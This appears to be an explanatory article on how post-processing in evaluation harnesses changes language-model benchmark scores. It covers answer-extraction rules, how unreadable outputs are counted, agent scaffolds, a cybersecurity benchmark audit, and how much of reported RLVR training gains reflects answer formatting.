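# Post-processing that raises AI evaluation scores without changing the model

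## What post-processing does between a model and its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and most published claims about what a language model can do are based on benchmark scores. An evaluation harness is the software that sends the prompts, collects the model's text outputs, finds the answer in each one, compares it with a key and averages the results into a score. A post-processing step is any operation on an output after the model generates it and before anyone scores or sees it. Both harnesses and the products that companies build around models contain such steps. Developers can change these steps without changing the model, and this may change the score.

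One task in CTI-Bench, a benchmark for cybersecurity analysis, gives the model a description of a software vulnerability and asks for a CVSS vector, a standard string of codes that records how severe the flaw is. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) records one response to this task from Primus-Merged, a small security model. The model gave the correct vector, then filled most of the 32-line response with unrelated text about a "course unit". The harness has to find the answer in that response, and there is more than one reasonable rule for doing so. A rule that reads only the last line finds prose and returns nothing, while a rule that takes the last vector anywhere in the response finds the correct answer. If the harness uses the last-line rule, it must also either count the unreadable output as a failure or leave the question out of the average.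 The reported score is a single average over a thousand questions.

The two rules give different results for Primus-Merged on 96.5% of the questions where at least one of them finds a vector, but they never differ for GPT-5.4. The damage therefore depends heavily on how tidily a model writes its answers.

### Five stages and a formula

Berriche and colleagues write the whole path as a composition of functions:

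S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions and answer keys. P is the prompt specification, which turns each question into the text that the model receives. I is inference, which runs the model m with given length limits and sampling settings. E is extraction and scoring, and A is aggregation, which combines the graded questions into a headline figure. The model appears only once, inside I, and the evaluator chooses everything else.

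Their audit ran ten models through eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found problems at every stage. In RedSage-Bench's dataset, one question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload, and the answer key lists 60 instead of 52. CyberMetric's prompt tells the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 replied to most questions with a literal X. At the inference stage, SecEval limited output to five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The hosted version of GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The harness searched those messages for the letters A to D and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

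Extraction and scoring includes the choice between the two vector rules above and the denominator rule, which determines whether unreadable outputs count as wrong or are left out of the average. Aggregation can then hide the difference, for instance by placing the score from a task that leaves out unreadable outputs beside the score from one that counts them as wrong, since both scores are percentages.

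### Two senses of "the model did not change"

Post-processing in the strict sense leaves the model's outputs unchanged and alters only the software that handles them afterward. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B once over the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored the same responses under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, while taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which matched phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes extracted a number from an intermediate step.

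In the wide sense, only the weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Verma also varied the response length limit for the same model and questions. The score was 0.08% at 8 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024 tokens. The limit changed the outputs but not the weights. At 8 tokens, every response hit the limit, nearly always before reaching an answer.

What follows deals mainly with post-processing in the strict sense, because when the text stays the same, any change in the score must come from the software. Berriche and colleagues use the term re-scoring for experiments that take stored outputs, change one later step, and compute the score again. Re-generation changes an earlier step, such as the prompt or the length limit, and collects new outputs. It costs more and is harder to repeat with a hosted model, since the company may change the model without changing its name. Re-scoring is possible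 only if someone kept the raw text. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a pipeline designed for this, in which one program queries the models and stores every response, and a separate program scores them. New metrics can then be applied without querying the models again.

Re-scoring will miss the effects of prompts and inference settings, though. Berriche and colleagues replaced each benchmark's own settings with a common set and then separated the effects. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the prompts and inference settings reshuffled the ranking of the ten models more than changing the extraction did.

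Agent scaffolds are a borderline case of post-processing. A scaffold is software that lets a model work over many steps by offering tools, running the commands the model writes and feeding the results back. It acts on outputs after generation, as post-processing does, but it also shapes the model's next input and so changes later outputs, which puts it outside the strict sense of the term. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code.

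In some newer results, the scaffold seems to affect scores less. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved 75.5% of tasks under the same plain scaffold. They did slightly worse under their developers' own scaffolds, at 73.6% and 69.8%, though the comparison covered only 53 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds and found that the scaffold mainly changed how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

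Whether post-processing distorts a score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing across several scaffolds to evaluate a model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system to evaluate a deployed system. People still disagree about whether a published score should describe the model or the deployed system.

### Four families of step

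Almost any benchmark that lets a model write freely needs **answer extraction**. In a typical example from *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a model ends its solution with "so the total is 42 dollars", and a program has to extract the 42. A rule that takes the last number nearly always returns an answer, but sometimes the wrong one. A strict rule accepts only what the model has put in an answer box, a piece of mathematical markup that the prompt asks for. It returns fewer answers but exposes outputs that are malformed or cut short, which is why Verma prefers it. Other harnesses use a second language model to extract the answer. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 this way, and human annotators found it right in 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases.

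**Reformatting** steps change the form of an output and are supposed to leave its content alone. The evaluation software that NVIDIA documents removes the markdown fences around program code, combines the code with tests, runs the result in a sealed container and checks whether it finishes without error. If the fences were left in, a correct Python program would fail on its first line. Other reformatting steps remove a model's preliminary reasoning before grading, or convert numbers so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Reformatting is the least suspect type of post-processing, mostly with good reason.

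**Citation back-filling.** In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. *SurGE* (2025) describes this retrieve-then-generate order as the typical design. An answer is grounded when its statements rest on sources, or, as *RAGSmith* (2025) puts it, when it is "auditable, sentence by sentence, against known sources". This retrieval happens before generation, so it is not post-processing, but citations can be added either while the model writes the answer or afterward.

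Back-filling attaches sources to text that already exists. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) classes RARR and CiteFix as post-hoc methods. RARR adds a check of each claim, and CiteFix corrects the citations of a retrieval system. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, describes systems that answer from the model's memory, then look for evidence and revise the answer to fit it. A reader sees the same bracketed number in every case. The source may well support the sentence (citation correctness) even if it had no influence on what the model wrote (a lack of citation faithfulness). Some methods try to trace each statement back through the model's internal signals, which adds a second stage of computation, according to *C²-Cite* (2026).

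**Filtering and selecting.** A filter removes material from an answer before the user sees it. *RAGSmith* describes systems that draft an answer, check each claim against retrieved sources, and patch or delete the ones that fail. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and seven have support. If a filter deletes two unsupported claims and one supported claim, the supported share rises from 70% to 86%, but the reader loses a true statement.

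A filter can also replace the whole answer. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), an invalid citation triggers up to three new attempts, and if those fail, the system returns a fixed sentence saying that it cannot answer from the documents. A single score therefore mixes re-generation (the new attempts) with post-processing (the fixed sentence). Selection also works on whole outputs, with software picking one of several candidates the model writes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists candidate selection among the scaffold-level choices behind differences of 2 to 4% between setups that use models of the same generation.

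### The arithmetic of unread answers

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, uses the term extraction rate for the share of a model's outputs in which an extractor finds an answer. When unread outputs count as wrong, the score splits into two factors:

accuracy over all questions = extraction rate × accuracy among the answers read

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 outputs state the right answer, but the extractor reads only 60 of the 100, and 42 of those 60 are right. The extraction rate is 0.60, accuracy among the answers read is 0.70, and the score is 42%. If the harness drops the 40 unread outputs from the average, the score rises to 42 out of 60, or 70%. A better extractor that reads all 100 outputs also raises the score to 70%.

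The two scores of 70% match by chance, because 28 of the 40 unread outputs in this example were right, the same proportion as among the read ones. If only 10 of them had been right, the better extractor would give a score of 52%, while the dropping rule would still give 70%. Dropping unread outputs assumes that they are right as often as the rest, but outputs that are garbled or cut short are often wrong.

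Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case on a task that asks for the weakness behind each of 1,000 vulnerabilities. The extractor could read only two of Gemma-4's outputs, and both were right. CTI-Bench's own rule excludes unreadable outputs, which gives a score of 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Many of them contained no answer to recover (one repeated the same number over and over), so 0.2% was a fair score for that text. But it was a poor guide to the model, since the same weights scored 70.9% on new outputs generated under the common settings.

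Whether unreadable responses stay in the denominator hardly matters when the extractor can parse nearly every response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, but only 71 of its 102,048 responses were unreadable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that following a format partly depends on ability in the language. Its extractor at first failed on 97.99% of the Korean responses from one small model, Gemma-3-4B-It, compared with 13.33% of the English ones. Under that rule, the model's Korean score could not have exceeded about 2%, however many questions it answered correctly. After an improvement to the Korean extractor, the failure rate was below 15% for every model, so most of the responses first counted as unreadable did contain an answer.

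A high extraction rate does not guarantee an accurate score. Verma's loose rule on GSM8K fell back on the last number when none of its phrases matched, so it almost always returned something. Its losses came from reading the wrong number.

The meaning of a rise from 42% to 70% therefore depends on what changed and who receives the output. If the evaluator installed a better extractor, the old score was too low and the new one is a corrected measurement of the same model. If that extractor also runs inside a product, such as a tutoring app that displays only the extracted answer, the product has improved, because users get 28 more right answers in every hundred. If the evaluator only began dropping unread outputs, nobody gets more right answers, because the same 40 outputs are still unreadable.

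Whether to read answers strictly or leniently also depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Berriche and colleagues read answers leniently because they found that none of their eight benchmarks is meant to test whether a model follows a format. If a benchmark were meant to test that, because another program must parse the output, the strict rule would be right and the lenient rule would score the model too high.

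The illusion does most harm when models are compared. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, but the extractor can read only 60% of one model's outputs and 95% of the other's. If 70% of the readable answers are correct for each model and unread outputs count as wrong, the models score 42% and 66.5%. *AuditKIT* (2026) reports a small real example in which three models labelled the sentiment of 100 short texts. Llama-2-13b scored 58%, while the others scored 90% and 93%. It became competitive once a pattern-matching rule extracted the labels from its unchanged outputs.

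Lyu shows the same effect between a model and a version of it trained further on mathematics. When asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The further-trained version also ends with B, but puts it in an answer box. An extractor that reads only the box marks the original model wrong and the further-trained version right.

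## Experiments that score the same outputs with different answer extractors

Lyu's example covers a single question, where the letter B counts as wrong in a sentence and right in a box. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how much such differences matter across thousands of outputs, and some of the groups used human readers as the reference.

### How each kind of extractor works

Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest year and offers A (Venus), B (Mars), C (Mercury) and D (Earth). A model responds:

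`A planet closer to the Sun orbits faster. Mercury is closest, so the answer is \boxed{C}. Option D takes 365 days.`

Any person would read this as C. The simplest extractors look for a standalone capital letter from A to D. One that takes the first such letter returns A, because the response opens with the article "A". One that takes the last returns D, from the aside about Earth. Both rules return a letter, so the extraction rate looks high even though both readings are wrong. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a real output in which a last-letter rule picked up the "C" of a unit of measurement.

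Pattern rules are narrower. A rule that reads only the answer box returns C here, but finds nothing if a model never uses a box. A rule that looks for "the answer is" followed directly by a letter finds nothing here, because the box's markup comes between them. The usual remedy is to try several patterns in order. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, takes the last boxed number. If there is none, it tries the last number in bold, then in double brackets, then after a label such as "score", and finally any whole number in the valid range, with each fallback finding more answers on weaker evidence.

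Scoring by log-probability ignores the written response, so there is nothing to extract. The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:" and checks which of the four letters is most likely to come next. This assumes that the model would begin its reply with a letter. Verma tried it on Qwen3-14B with 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The score was 75.8% with a plain-text prompt and 21.1%, slightly below chance, with chat formatting. The answers that the model wrote out under chat formatting scored 77.2%. The same comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so there is no standard correction.

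A second language model can also serve as the extractor, taking the question and the response and returning an answer such as "C". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* uses GPT-4o-mini this way and falls back on pattern matching when the model finds no answer. Designs differ in whether the extractor is given the correct answer. In *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark on time-series data, the extractor fills in a template with the correct values left blank. Berriche and colleagues include the correct answer in the prompt that asks GPT-5.4 to extract and grade, along with an instruction not to correct or infer anything. An extractor given the correct answer might be biased toward finding it in the response, so the results of this design need to be checked against human judgments.

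Jo and colleagues also propose a method they call Answer Regeneration. The software sends the question and the full response back to the model, followed by "Answer:", and the model writes a short final answer, here just "C". This requires a second request for every question. Log-probability scoring also runs the model again, so neither method is strictly re-scoring.

### Extractors against human readers

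Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, made an early systematic measurement of how accurately evaluation harnesses extract answers. Most harnesses use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team tested the expressions from three popular harnesses on 4,482 responses that people had labelled. OpenCompass's were the most accurate, extracting the right answer in 74.4% of the responses they could handle. The figure was 67.8% for LM Eval Harness, the software behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The team also trained xFinder, a family of language models, on 26,900 labelled responses solely to extract answers. A version with only 500 million parameters was 93.4% accurate on tasks absent from its training data.

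Many of the failures occurred because the models worded their answers freely. On a separate set of tasks, where prompts told the models how to end their answers, LM Eval Harness extracted 75.0% of the mathematical answers correctly, compared with 20.9% without that instruction.

A wrong extraction does not always produce a wrong score. If the key is C, the model picks B and the extractor reads A, the response is still correctly marked wrong. This is why OpenCompass's right-or-wrong verdicts matched the human labels 88.7% of the time, well above its extraction accuracy. But the remaining errors can affect some scores much more than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, depending on which harness's rules extracted its answers. xFinder gave 80.2%, so one of the three existing sets of rules was already about right, but nobody could have told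 which from the scores alone. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, InternLM2-1.8B-Chat ranked first of ten models under one harness's rules and fifth under another's.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, used a smaller sample but varied the prompt. They gave 50 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, to five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters under four prompts, producing 1,000 responses. Four doctoral students read the responses without seeing the answer key and recorded the final answer letter in each, or "no valid answer". The table shows each method's agreement with the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and multiplied by 100. The last column shows the students' agreement with one another.

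| Prompt | Regular expressions | Log-probabilities | xFinder (8 billion parameters) | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason first, then answer | 84.3 | not applicable | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

When the prompt fixes the format, regular expressions do almost as well as the trained reader. When models reason before answering, both methods get clearly worse, while people still agree. The team tuned its 18 expressions on sample outputs, so an untuned set would probably do worse than the table suggests.

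These differences reversed the ranking of two models. On OpenBookQA, a science test, with no format instruction, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.4% when regular expressions extracted the answers. With xFinder, Qwen2.5-7B rose to 85.2% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 81.4%. The five models were small and are now old, and responses were limited to 512 tokens. Current reasoning models write far more before they answer, which gives an extractor more chances to pick out the wrong text.

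### Reasoning models and a second request for the answer

Jo and colleagues studied that harder case using three Qwen3 models and two smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 line, with up to 4,096 tokens per response. Four of their five extraction rules work on ordinary responses: a strict match on phrases such as "the answer is", a search for bracketed letters, a longer list of phrases, and a last-letter rule. The fifth needs an extra line in the prompt specifying a set format, so its scores come from different outputs.

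On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under the strict phrases, 47.2% under bracketed letters, 66.8% under the last letter and 68.4% under the longer list. Part of that spread arose because the team had written the letter rules for four options, and MMLU-Pro often has more. LM Eval Harness's own rule for this benchmark gave 72.1%, and Answer Regeneration gave 77.0%. On GSM8K, all five models scored between 0.0% and 3.3% under the strict rule and between 76.0% and 95.0% under Answer Regeneration.

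On the original MMLU, Jo and colleagues compared regeneration with whichever rule suited each model best, which is a fairer test. Regeneration still scored higher for every model, by 1.2 to 5.0 points. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, whereas the strict rule had ranked the smallest first. The team counts this in the method's favor, but it is weak evidence because the expectation that larger models score higher could be wrong.

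It is less clear whether regeneration finds answers that the extractors missed or produces new ones. The team read 300 MMLU responses on which regeneration and extraction disagreed, and regeneration matched the human reading far more often. In the GSM8K disagreements they checked, regeneration was right 16.3% of the time and extraction 6.1%, so usually neither was right. Between 3% and 7% of the MMLU responses stopped before the reasoning was complete, and many of those contained no final answer, but regeneration still returns an answer for them.

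The score also depends on which model regenerates the answers. R1-Llama-8B's responses scored 68.8% when the same model regenerated the answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did, which suggests that regeneration does more than copy out an answer already in the response. Jo and colleagues describe the scores as generally similar across regenerators. That description fits Qwen3-32B's responses better, since they scored 86.9% with a one-billion-parameter regenerator and 87.1% with Qwen3-32B itself. They still recommend that each model regenerate its own answers.

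When a response is cut off before it gives an answer, the fix has to come before extraction. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of environmental decisions by language models, at first could not read about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models because the models hit the length limit while still reasoning. The study then let the models finish and asked for their choice in a fixed structure, with one follow-up question if that failed. After this change, between 96% and 100% of responses were readable.

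### The audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues' September 2026 audit is the broadest of these experiments. It covers 48,662 questions in 23 tasks and ten models: two commercial, four general open-weight and four trained by their developers for security work. The team checked eight benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault each and found 34 faults among the 120 combinations of benchmark and fault type. Of the 72 pipeline settings they checked, 36 were not specified in the documentation, and another 8 were documented differently from the released code.

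The largest effects are often not typical, so the table also gives medians. Some of these are calculated from the audit's scores for individual models.

| What changed | Same outputs? | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match replaced by prefix match, RedSage-Bench | Yes | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Unreadable answers counted, AthenaBench severity task | Yes | 85.4 | 55.9 |
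| Credit for related attackers, CTI-Bench | Yes | 30 | 14 |
| Sampling settings, CyberMetric | No | 40 | 1.9 |
| Prompt style, AthenaBench technique task | No | 40 | 7 |
| Log-probabilities instead of written answers, RedSage-Bench | No | 40.9 | 2.8 |

The clearest extractor result comes from RedSage-Bench, whose code computes three scores for every response and doesn't designate any of them as official. Two of these are exact match, which accepts a response only if it is identical to the answer key, and prefix match, which accepts any response that begins with the key. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, because it often wrote the correct letter and then added prose. RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the same project as the benchmark, went from 10.8% to 86.0%. The median gain was 1.3 points, but the gains were uneven, with six models gaining less than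 2 points and four gaining between 24 and 80. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both rules.

A similar split appears when the extractor looks for a CVSS vector. Overall, a rule that checks only the last line and a rule that accepts a vector anywhere in the response disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a vector. The disagreement rate was 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60.6% for GPT-OSS.

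**Unreadable answers in the denominator.** On CTI-Bench's root-cause task, Gemma-4 scored 100.0% on its two readable answers but 0.2% on all 1,000, the largest of several such gaps. On one task in SECURE, another of the eight benchmarks, Primus-Nemotron scored 100.0% on readable answers and 9.4% on all answers. On another SECURE task, Foundation-Sec's scores were 77.8% and 1.5%. Gaps of more than 5 points appeared on five accuracy tasks in CTI-Bench and SECURE, in 19 of the 50 model-task pairs. Counting the unreadable answers made little difference in the other 31, which included every pair with GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

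AthenaBench's severity task looks worse, with a median drop of 55.9 points among the nine affected models. A milder penalty would shrink that drop, because Berriche and colleagues gave each unreadable answer an error of 10 on a ten-point severity scale, which is further off than most wrong answers could be.

How much credit to give an answer is a separate choice. In one CTI-Bench task, the model names the group behind an attack. On one question, Llama-3.3 answered "Transparent Tribe" where the answer key had "SideCopy", a related group. The benchmark's strict rule counts this as wrong, while its lenient rule accepts it as plausible. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one raised Llama-3.3's score from 44% to 70% over 50 questions. The audit also reports a 70-point gap for this kind of task between CTI-Bench's lenient scores and AthenaBench's strict ones, but the two benchmarks ask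 different questions, so the difference in scoring rules cannot explain the whole gap.

Several of the audit's largest score gaps come from how the outputs were generated, not from how answers were extracted. RedSage-Bench's code stops a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break while it is still reasoning, so it returned empty text and scored 0.0%. Without the stop, it scored 85.9%. In CyberMetric, the placeholder "ANSWER: X" in the prompt led Foundation-Sec to return nothing on 490 of 500 questions and score 1.0%, while the unaffected models had a median of 91.9%. No extractor could have recovered answers from these empty responses. Gemma-4's 70.9% on the root-cause task also comes from new responses, generated under the audit's standardized pipeline.

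That pipeline changed prompts, inference settings, extraction and scoring together. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three ranks on at least one of the benchmarks, and the median move across all 80 pairs of model and benchmark was two ranks. Gemma-4, one of the ten models, rose on every benchmark, by up to seven ranks. All four security models fell three to seven ranks on MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, but when the team resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

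The audit separates the effect of new prompts and inference settings from the effect of a new extractor by computing rank correlations, where 1 means the order of the models stayed the same. On AthenaBench, the new prompts and settings gave a correlation of 0.34 with the old order, while changing the extractor on the new outputs gave 0.99. On SECURE the figures were 0.80 and 0.58, so the extractor mattered more there. On MMLU-CS both were low, at 0.25 and 0.20. The finding that nine of ten models moved is therefore good evidence that benchmark pipelines matter, but it does not isolate the effect of extractors.

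### Errors in both directions

Strict rules miss right answers, and the losses can be very large, as Primus-Merged's 0.3% shows. Loose rules can credit answers the model never gave, an error that is easier to overlook because the scores look plausible. GPT-OSS scored 0.1% on RedSage-Bench under both exact and prefix match, but 25.5% under the benchmark's third rule, which searches the response for a letter. The questions have four options, so guessing would also score about 25%, and the rule was probably picking up stray letters. With new outputs, GPT-OSS scored between 80% and 90% on each of the benchmark's five tasks, so neither earlier score reflected the model's ability.

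SECURE was released without an answer extractor, so one had to be written for the audit. On one task, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the list of options in 950 of 1,072 responses. The extractor took the first letter it found, which in a repeated list is always A, so some of those responses were marked right only because the correct answer was A.

Model-based extractors can return an answer when the response has no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built responses in which the reasoning supports one option and the last line names another. Their human readers would mark such a response as having no valid answer, but the larger xFinder model did so in only 1.3% of cases. For responses that argued for two different options, it did so in 3.3%. The researchers also gave it text that listed the options and claimed that one was correct without naming it. With one such text on MMLU-Redux,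 the larger model returned a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were right because it was answering the question itself. The smaller xFinder model returned a letter for up to 96.9% of such texts, but was right no more often than chance.

How much this inflates real scores depends on how often models contradict themselves. The annotators found conflicting answers in 23 of the 1,000 natural responses, including 11 of the 250 in which the model reasoned first. That suggests it raises these models' scores by a few points at most, far less than a strict rule can lower them.

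Researchers also disagree about how to read a response that contains several answers. Berriche and colleagues tell their extractor to take the final or most prominent one, whereas Molfese and colleagues count the response as invalid. A user who looks only at the last line would agree with Berriche and colleagues, but a teacher marking the reasoning would not.

The errors can be much larger when a model judges whether an answer means the same as the answer key. Jo and colleagues had several models grade Qwen3-32B's responses on TriviaQA, a trivia test with open-ended answers. The score was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the grader and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. Regeneration followed by a plain text comparison gave 55.3%. In a human check of 100 responses, Qwen3-32B tended to reject correct answers and R1-Llama-8B tended to accept wrong ones.

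The reader in the cybersecurity audit was much more reliable. People agreed with all 80 of its decisions in a random sample. Its seven errors among the 120 difficult cases included both credit wrongly withheld and credit wrongly given, such as for answers that the model had never committed to. Sonnet 4.6 regraded the outputs of the other nine models and agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 was both the reader and one of the models being tested, so the team also checked for favoritism. Switching readers changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.22 points. A strong reader with a narrow instruction seems reliable on short factual answers, but that does not carry over to weak readers or looser tasks.

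### When the format is part of the test

All of this assumes that a correct answer in the wrong place still counts as correct. CTI-Bench's prompt asks for the severity vector on the last line, and Primus-Merged followed the vector with unrelated prose. If a company's software reads only the last line, that response fails, as a strict score would predict. But the company could write a looser rule in a few minutes that would accept the response. A strict score is therefore most informative when the software that reads the responses is hard to change.

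Verma recommends using one validated extractor for every model, except in studies that measure format compliance itself. But many benchmark developers never state whether they intend to measure it. CTI-Bench's prompt requires the vector on the last line, but its code accepts one anywhere in the response, which suggests that its developers did not much care where it appeared.

*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change over time, uses an explicitly strict rule. A response must contain "Final Answer:" followed by a value, and anything else counts as wrong, including a response cut off at the length limit. The benchmark also releases the raw outputs and flags each one that the extractor could not parse, so readers who disagree with the rule can compute the lenient score. *TS-Skill* is lenient about wording but gives zero for any field that its extractor cannot find. Excluding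 those fields from the average would let a model raise its score by leaving out the hard parts.

Asking for a strict format can also change which ability the benchmark measures. In Molfese and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to reply only with "Answer:" and a letter made extraction nearly perfect. It also lowered accuracy on science and mathematics questions by about 5 points compared with no format instruction, with xFinder extracting the answers, probably because the models couldn't reason before answering. Accuracy on humanities questions changed little. Letting the model reason freely and asking for the formatted answer afterward, as *Beyond the greenwash* does, avoids most of that loss.

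## How much of a reported training gain is answer format

Molfese and colleagues made answers easy to extract by adding one instruction to the prompt. Training can also make answers easier to extract, and the effect can carry over to later prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers give a model problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and code, and sample several responses to each. A program checks the responses, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The program must find an answer before checking it, so it contains its own extractor. If that extractor reads only an answer box, a correct answer outside the box gets no reward, and training pushes the model to use the box as well as to answer correctly.

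*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GSM8K question on which the model did essentially the same arithmetic before and after training. It reached the correct answer both times, but only the trained version added the tag that a strict scorer requires. With a more lenient extractor, the model would have gained that point without any training.

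The same thing can happen across a whole benchmark. In the earlier example, two equally accurate models scored 42% and 66.5%. If they were one model before and after training, its developers would report a gain of 24.5 points.

### One set of outputs, two extractors

Lyu measures the answer-format part of a gain without repeating any training. A base model and the version that RLVR produced from it answer the same questions under the same prompts. A harness extractor, copied from public evaluation or training code, scores the stored outputs of both models. A second, fixed extractor then scores the same outputs. It accepts a letter in the answer box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it marks the question wrong.

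With h for the harness extractor and f for the fixed one, the definitions are:

reported gain = accuracy(trained, h) − accuracy(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = accuracy(trained, f) − accuracy(base, f)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

The question about a runner's speed comes from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. On 500 of its questions, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gains 30.6 points when the extractor reads only the box, but 9.8 points when the fixed extractor reads the same outputs. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%.

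Even 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. Most of the 56 did contain an answer, often a whole option written out on its own line, which the fixed extractor's rules do not cover. Five extractors applied to these outputs give four different gains:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
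| simple-evals (OpenAI) | A line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| MATH evaluation code | The box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The box only | +30.6 |

Simple-evals shows a loss because it looks for a line that the models were not prompted to write. Language models that read the answers to a sample of 80 questions judged both the base and trained models 90% accurate. So training may have improved the answers on this benchmark very little or not at all, although two widely available extractors show a 30-point gain.

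### The 82% result and where it fails

Lyu repeated this for seven pairs of base and trained models. The main result covers the four pairs that showed a clear gain to split, all with about 7 billion parameters. Three of the base models are Qwen models and one is a Mistral model, and all four trained versions come from the SimpleRL project. The benchmarks were MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which lie outside the models' mathematics training. Developers often cite gains on such tests as evidence that skills learned in training transfer.

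Each comparison uses one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one harness extractor. The main result includes only comparisons where the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor found answers at similar rates in both models' outputs. Across these 46 comparisons, the reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the fixed-extractor gain averaged 4.0, so 82% of the total reported gain was format gain.

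Part of the reported gain came from the trained models boxing their answers more often. Among outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. Training also improved the mathematics itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and on GSM8K, both groups boxed at least 96% of their answers, and the box-only extractors and the fixed extractor measured almost identical gains of nearly 10 points per comparison.

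The 82% figure changes fairly little with the prompt and the selection rule. It is 79% when the prompt asks for a boxed answer, 86% when it does not, and 75% when every comparison with a non-zero gain is counted. Lyu also replaced the fixed extractor with language models that read 2,720 full responses, without the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each one, and this gave a share of 77%. No person has checked the responses, and a test of whether the language models and the extractor agreed, using a rule set in advance, was inconclusive because the sample was too small.

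The choice of harness extractor matters much more. The two box-only extractors gave format shares of 85% and 83%, while Qwen2.5-Math's, which also reads letters in the text, gave 56%. The box-only pair supplied 89% of the total reported gain, so the pooled figure of 82% mostly describes them. Lyu also chose to pair them with these benchmarks, since their own repositories do not use them that way. The pooled figure is best read as the format share when someone applies an extractor built for mathematics to a multiple-choice test.

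The result did not hold on the one larger pair with enough gain to split, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO method. The format share for this pair was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had declared beforehand that a share below 40% here would limit the claim to models of 7 billion parameters and below. But size may not be the reason. The 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when asked for one, compared with 42.2% for the smaller base models, so it had little formatting left to learn.

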